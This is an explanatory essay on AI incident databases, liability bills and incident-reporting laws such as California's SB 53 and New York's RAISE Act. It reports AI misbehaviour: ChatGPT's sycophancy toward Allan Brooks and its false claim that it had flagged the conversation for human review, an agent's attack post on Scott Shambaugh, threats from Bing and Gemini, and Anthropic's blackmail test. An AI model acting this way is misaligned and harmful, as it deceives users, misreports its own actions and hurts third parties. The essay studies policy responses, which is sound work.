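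Members of Congress have proposed changes to liability law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, but that would not have helped Shambaugh. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and could hold a developer responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

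The SAFE AI Act comes closest to describing what happened to Shambaugh. Its discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released the draft. As of 4 December the proposal was not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

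If MJ Rathbun acted alone, its article was clearly an unintended action against a third party, but if the operator ordered it, a developer could argue that somebody had intended it. Whether the agent acted alone, a question Shambaugh was inclined to set aside, might therefore determine whether a victim could recover anything from the developer. The victim would also have to show whose model wrote the article. The proposed law is aimed at companies that build the most advanced models, but OpenClaw can also run on smaller models that anyone may download.

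To address the problem of the missing owner, Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their operators liable and let others trace who owns them. Platforms would have a duty to enforce these rules. They would have dealt with his problem more directly than suing a model maker. But they would be hard to apply without affecting people, because an operator who wants to hide can have an agent pose as a human. To be certain, a platform would have to check the identity of everyone who writes under a pseudonym.

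## Incident records and the case for transparency rules

When J. Nathan Matias asked in November 2026 whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment, two large public collections of AI failures already existed. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A rising number of entries in these collections is poor evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, but the reasons for this make a fairly good argument for requiring companies to disclose more.

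### How a news story becomes a record

Anybody can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. If editors decide that it describes an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, they file it under a new or existing incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors sent 84% of the submissions, and most contributors send in articles they happen to read.

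The AI Incident Database combines Bing's threats to Marvin von Hagen and Seth Lazar into one incident with seven reports, including a tweet from each man. The record lists Microsoft and OpenAI among the harmed parties. The record for Tay has 28 reports. Tay evidently got more news coverage, but it didn't necessarily do four times as much harm.

The OECD's monitor uses a language model, not volunteers, to sort groups of related articles from a news service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. By 2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes articles in a four-day window, so a death, a lawsuit over it a year later and a magazine feature after that can be recorded as three incidents.

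Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into either collection as a series of filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and get it to someone who will publish it. The database then has to pick up the story, and the story has to fit its definition. Small differences at each filter multiply. Suppose, as an illustration, that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance:

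0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53  
0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

Even if both kinds of harm were equally common, the first would appear in the records about 34 times as often as the second. Among the harms most likely to be recorded, the researchers list a shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy fits that description almost exactly. Their example of a harm that is seldom recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few journalists write in English.

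The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

Even if the first two stay the same, a count can double because newspapers have become twice as interested.

### Counting conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for one kind of harm. They asked how many conversations there were, in 2024 and in 2025, in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

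The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database was misleading in another way. A program that estimated the number of harms behind each entry gave a total of 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

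The researchers then used web traffic and OpenAI's published figures to estimate the real numbers. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million had a bad reply, and about 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million did.

2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60%  
2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million ≈ 33%

On these estimates, the number of bad replies rose by two-thirds, but each conversation became much less likely to contain one. Allowing for errors in the inputs, the researchers gave a 59% probability that growing use had increased total harm while the rate of harm fell or held steady, 10% that the rate was rising, and 32% that the data supported no clear answer.

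The 60% is an assumption. It is roughly the rate OpenAI reported for an older model on "challenging" conversations about suicide, and the researchers applied it to all conversations about suicide with every company's chatbot. Ordinary conversations probably go better, so 2.4 million may be much too high. The improvement in 2025 also comes from OpenAI's tests of its own newer models. Mengesha and colleagues are open about these assumptions and had little other data to use. Still, the best available answer to whether chatbots are becoming safer for suicidal people depends largely on what OpenAI reports about its own models.

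People who work on AI risk would like better figures. In the same team's survey of 44 of them, 90% rated the project's aims as needed or greatly needed, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound. The team had already interviewed 29 of the 44 about the project, and the survey does not show what the wider public wants.

### What companies reportedly do afterwards

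Incident records also contain some information about how companies respond. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC, with one news article for each. They had a language model list every response the article reported, such as an apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawn feature, and sort them into 32 types. This produced results for 6,893 entries.

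Investigations were the most common type of response, appearing in 30% to 43% of these entries, depending on the collection. Courts, police or regulators had acted in 34% to 45% of entries. Restrictions on a system or its use were less common, at 20% to 25%. An open denial or refusal to act appeared in 3% to 4%.

To check the sorting, two people independently labelled 300 entries. They agreed on 66% of the labels that either of them chose. The model agreed with each person somewhat more than they agreed with each other, which suggests that its labels are about as reliable as a person's. But the people and the model had only the names of the 32 types, without definitions, so they might have misinterpreted the types in the same way.

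The larger problem is that newspapers report lawsuits but seldom hear about repairs. These records may therefore miss companies that quietly retrain their models, as well as companies that ignore complaints. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and they count announced plans the same as completed ones. Their labelling model also marked Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT as a case where somebody had restricted a system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

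This research is a useful description of what the public hears. It cannot show whether companies usually fix hostile or defamatory output, because most of that information stays inside the companies.

### Allan Brooks's transcript

The case for transparency rules begins with the fact that only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers can study a social network from outside by collecting what it shows people, but they can't do this with a chatbot, as Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Outsiders depend on users to publish what happened, and most users have no reason to.

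In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks spent 300 hours in the conversation and escaped the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. Brooks then let Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, study the whole transcript.

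*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The tools were classifiers, programs that check a text for a particular trait, which OpenAI had developed in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released publicly. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages, and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special.

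Adler ran these tools himself, months after the conversation. His result shows that OpenAI could have detected the problem, but not whether it received a warning, because the company has not said whether it was using the tools at the time. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but the transcript is not enough to establish this. The 85% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often ChatGPT agrees unwaveringly in ordinary conversations, which OpenAI could find out by running the same classifiers on a large sample of them.

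What happened when Brooks complained is clearer. He told ChatGPT to report itself, and it claimed the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a review. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about severe psychological harm, and they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. If he had given up then, his case would not have appeared in any incident database, although OpenAI would have had the conversation and his emails.

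### Rates that only companies can measure

OpenAI also has machinery for finding such conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that scan what users write and do, and flag conversations for assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is

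0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week.

Signs of psychosis in a user's messages do not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened it. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That is encouraging, but without the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether the rate fell from 50% to 17.5% or from 2% to 0.7%.

The company chose to publish these figures and could stop. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". This need not involve dishonesty, since a company that measures ten things and publishes only the three that improved can still report those three truthfully.

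Researchers without access to company data have to improvise. *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes a study in which MIT researchers and others had chatbots play distressed users, based on 18 publicly reported cases, in conversations with other chatbots. Such a simulation can show that a model responds badly to a certain kind of person, but not how many such people there are or what the company's filters would have done.

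Outsiders find the causes of these incidents as hard to study as their rates. Even Adler, who had a million words to read, could not see which safeguards were running. This is a strong argument for giving someone besides the company access, though not necessarily the public. Because the conversations are so private, there are good reasons to limit access.

### Belli's case for outside audits

Belli co-founded Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning in 2017. Social media companies were then beginning to give researchers access to their data, but the access did not last. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Twitter began charging academics large fees for data in 2023, and Meta shut down its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Belli concludes that a company will withdraw voluntary access when it becomes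 inconvenient. He contrasts voluntary access with the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a legal right to data from large platforms.

Belli thinks chatbot companies are now where social media companies once were. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both rely mainly on companies to assess themselves, so a company chooses the test and decides what counts as harmful behaviour. He prefers the way Europe regulates food, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples.

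Chatbots are harder to inspect than food. Inspectors can measure salmonella in a chicken, but there is no similarly settled measure of a safe reply to someone who describes suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues found no validated method for monitoring AI systems after release. An authority would have to define a safe reply itself, and companies would then train their models to meet that definition, much as Anthropic trained Claude on scenarios resembling its own blackmail test.

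Audits also raise privacy concerns, Belli's second subject. He worries about what companies will do with secrets that people tell only to a chatbot, and an auditor who reads the conversations would learn those secrets too. An auditor could avoid most of this exposure by running classifiers inside the company's systems and taking only the totals, and by using invented users for closer tests. In the summer of 2025, an auditor with that kind of access could have asked OpenAI how often ChatGPT showed unwavering agreement in very long conversations, which the company already had a tool to measure.

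### The main reporting duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train "frontier models", those that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

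- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision.
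- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only those reports that come from developers. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, and face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than a bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

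New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments, which bring it closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments define a large developer by its revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them.

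The EU's AI Act has two routes for reporting serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues explain that companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems must report to national authorities, while companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. Ordinary chatbots are generally not high-risk under the Act, so the second route is the relevant one. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and deaths or serious harm to someone's health that the AI led to, even indirectly. Nobody has to publish the reports or combine those from the two routes.

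The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is voluntary. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents but set no deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

### Would the four best-known incidents have been reportable?

Suppose that all these rules had been in force, with the same signatories, when each incident happened.

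| Incident | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing threatens users, 2023 | No | No | Probably not | If Microsoft considered it serious |
| Gemini tells Vidhay Reddy to die, 2024 | No | No | Probably not | No, as Google has not signed |
| Grok's antisemitic and violent posts, 2025 | No | Almost certainly not | Arguable | Only if xAI took part and considered it serious |
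| An agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, 2026 | No | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Only if a signatory's model wrote it and the company found out |

**Bing.** Nobody died or was physically injured, which alone rules out SB 53. The model was also probably too small, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of California's threshold. Even with a lower threshold, the duty to report would fall on OpenAI because it trained the model, although Microsoft ran the chatbot and received the complaints.

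Gemini's message frightened Reddy for more than a day, but fear is not a bodily injury. If he had harmed himself, Google might have had to report it in Europe, where an indirect contribution to serious harm is enough. California would require a "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define. The message broke Google's policies, but if that counted as a loss of control, so would every failed safeguard. Adam Raine's death also fits the European definition much better than the Californian one, though OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it and would presumably have denied that it had anything to report.

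**Grok.** Several European countries prohibit Holocaust denial, and a regulator could argue that Grok's antisemitic posts breached laws protecting fundamental rights. xAI might reply that a chatbot's words do not breach such laws. A report would have added little to what people already knew, because the posts were public and xAI explained them within four days. A confidential report to a Californian office would have given the public less information than xAI volunteered, but the office might have demanded the test results that xAI left out.

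New York's original text came closest to covering the Shambaugh incident. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists "A model autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among the law's reportable events. If the agent acted alone, that is a good description of what it did. But the event also had to suggest a risk of critical harm, which an insulting blog post hardly does, and New York has since rewritten the law to resemble California's. The developer would also have had to learn of the post and recognise it as its own model's work, even though the operator kept switching between models.

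SB 53 mentions extortion by an unsupervised model, but it would cover a real version of Anthropic's blackmail test only if the blackmail led to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

These results may be reasonable, since California wrote its law for catastrophes and an emergency office that received a report of every rude reply would soon stop reading them. But such a law would not record the Bing and Gemini incidents that people cite to support it. This is a particular problem for the warning-shot argument. If small failures predict large ones, regulators need reports of the small ones, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. California's list includes only one kind of near miss, a model that deceives its own developer.

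### Laws made after striking events

Striking events can lead to legislation. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), called them focusing events because they suddenly draw the attention of the public and politicians to the same problem. The US Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. The spill helped a law pass the following year, mainly by winning votes for it rather than by supplying its ideas.

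Such events can also mislead. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, news coverage makes examples easier to recall, and politicians respond to the growing alarm. A chatbot's threat is well suited to starting one because it is frightening and short enough to fit in a screenshot. People harmed by a bad credit-scoring model, by contrast, may not even know it. A government that set its priorities by counting incident records would probably put too much effort into chatbots and too little into systems like credit scoring.

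This is a good reason not to ban a product because of one transcript. It is a weaker argument against requiring measurement, because measurement is how a government would find out that a vivid failure was rare. In the study of conversations about suicide, the incident records suggested a crisis that had grown tenfold, but the estimated rate of bad replies had nearly halved.

Rules written after a scandal may also fit only that scandal. Europe's ban on sexualised images of real people followed Grok's picture editing and does not address the chatbot's written abuse. SB 53 has almost the opposite problem. Its findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which were still largely forecasts, and its reporting duty misses nearly everything chatbots had already done to people in public. A rule about procedure would probably stay useful longer than either. A duty to count complaints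 about threats, keep the relevant logs and report the results in the same form each year would apply to whatever chatbots say next. California's SB 243 goes a small way in this direction by requiring an annual count of crisis referrals, but other things are worth counting too.

Companies can reasonably object to the cost of defining a threat, training a classifier, checking its mistakes by hand and protecting the users whose conversations are sampled. OpenAI and Google do much of this already, but a small company might not be able to. SB 53 deals with that by limiting its heaviest duties to large developers. It also lets companies remove trade secrets from published documents if they explain what kind of information they removed and keep the originals for five years.

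Preventing empty disclosure is harder. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Google in particular wrote at length about responsibility, but none of the four named anyone accountable when a chatbot behaved irresponsibly. Georgetown Law (2025) similarly argues that, for OpenAI's mental health figures, occasional blog posts with "self-selected metrics do not suffice" and the public needs consistent measures over time. Even a generous disclosure can omit important information, as xAI's did when it published prompts that lacked the instructions it later blamed.

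These are arguments for a more exact duty. A company has much less room to choose flattering numbers if a regulator specifies in advance, as Mengesha and colleagues do, what kind of reply to count, in which conversations, and in which year. An auditor would still have to check the company's answers. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has no equivalent rule against understating how often a chatbot threatens people.

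Existing law may reduce the need for transparency rules, but it doesn't cover every case. Courts, police or regulators had acted in at least a third of the entries that Popchanovska and colleagues classified, and they can demand documents that journalists can't get. The European Commission can require X to explain how it assessed Grok, and a judge can order a company to hand over its logs. But the Commission's powers apply only if the chatbot is part of a large platform or search engine, and a lawsuit needs a victim who knows about the harm and can afford to sue. Even when someone sues, the evidence may stay private, as Adam Raine's full conversations have.
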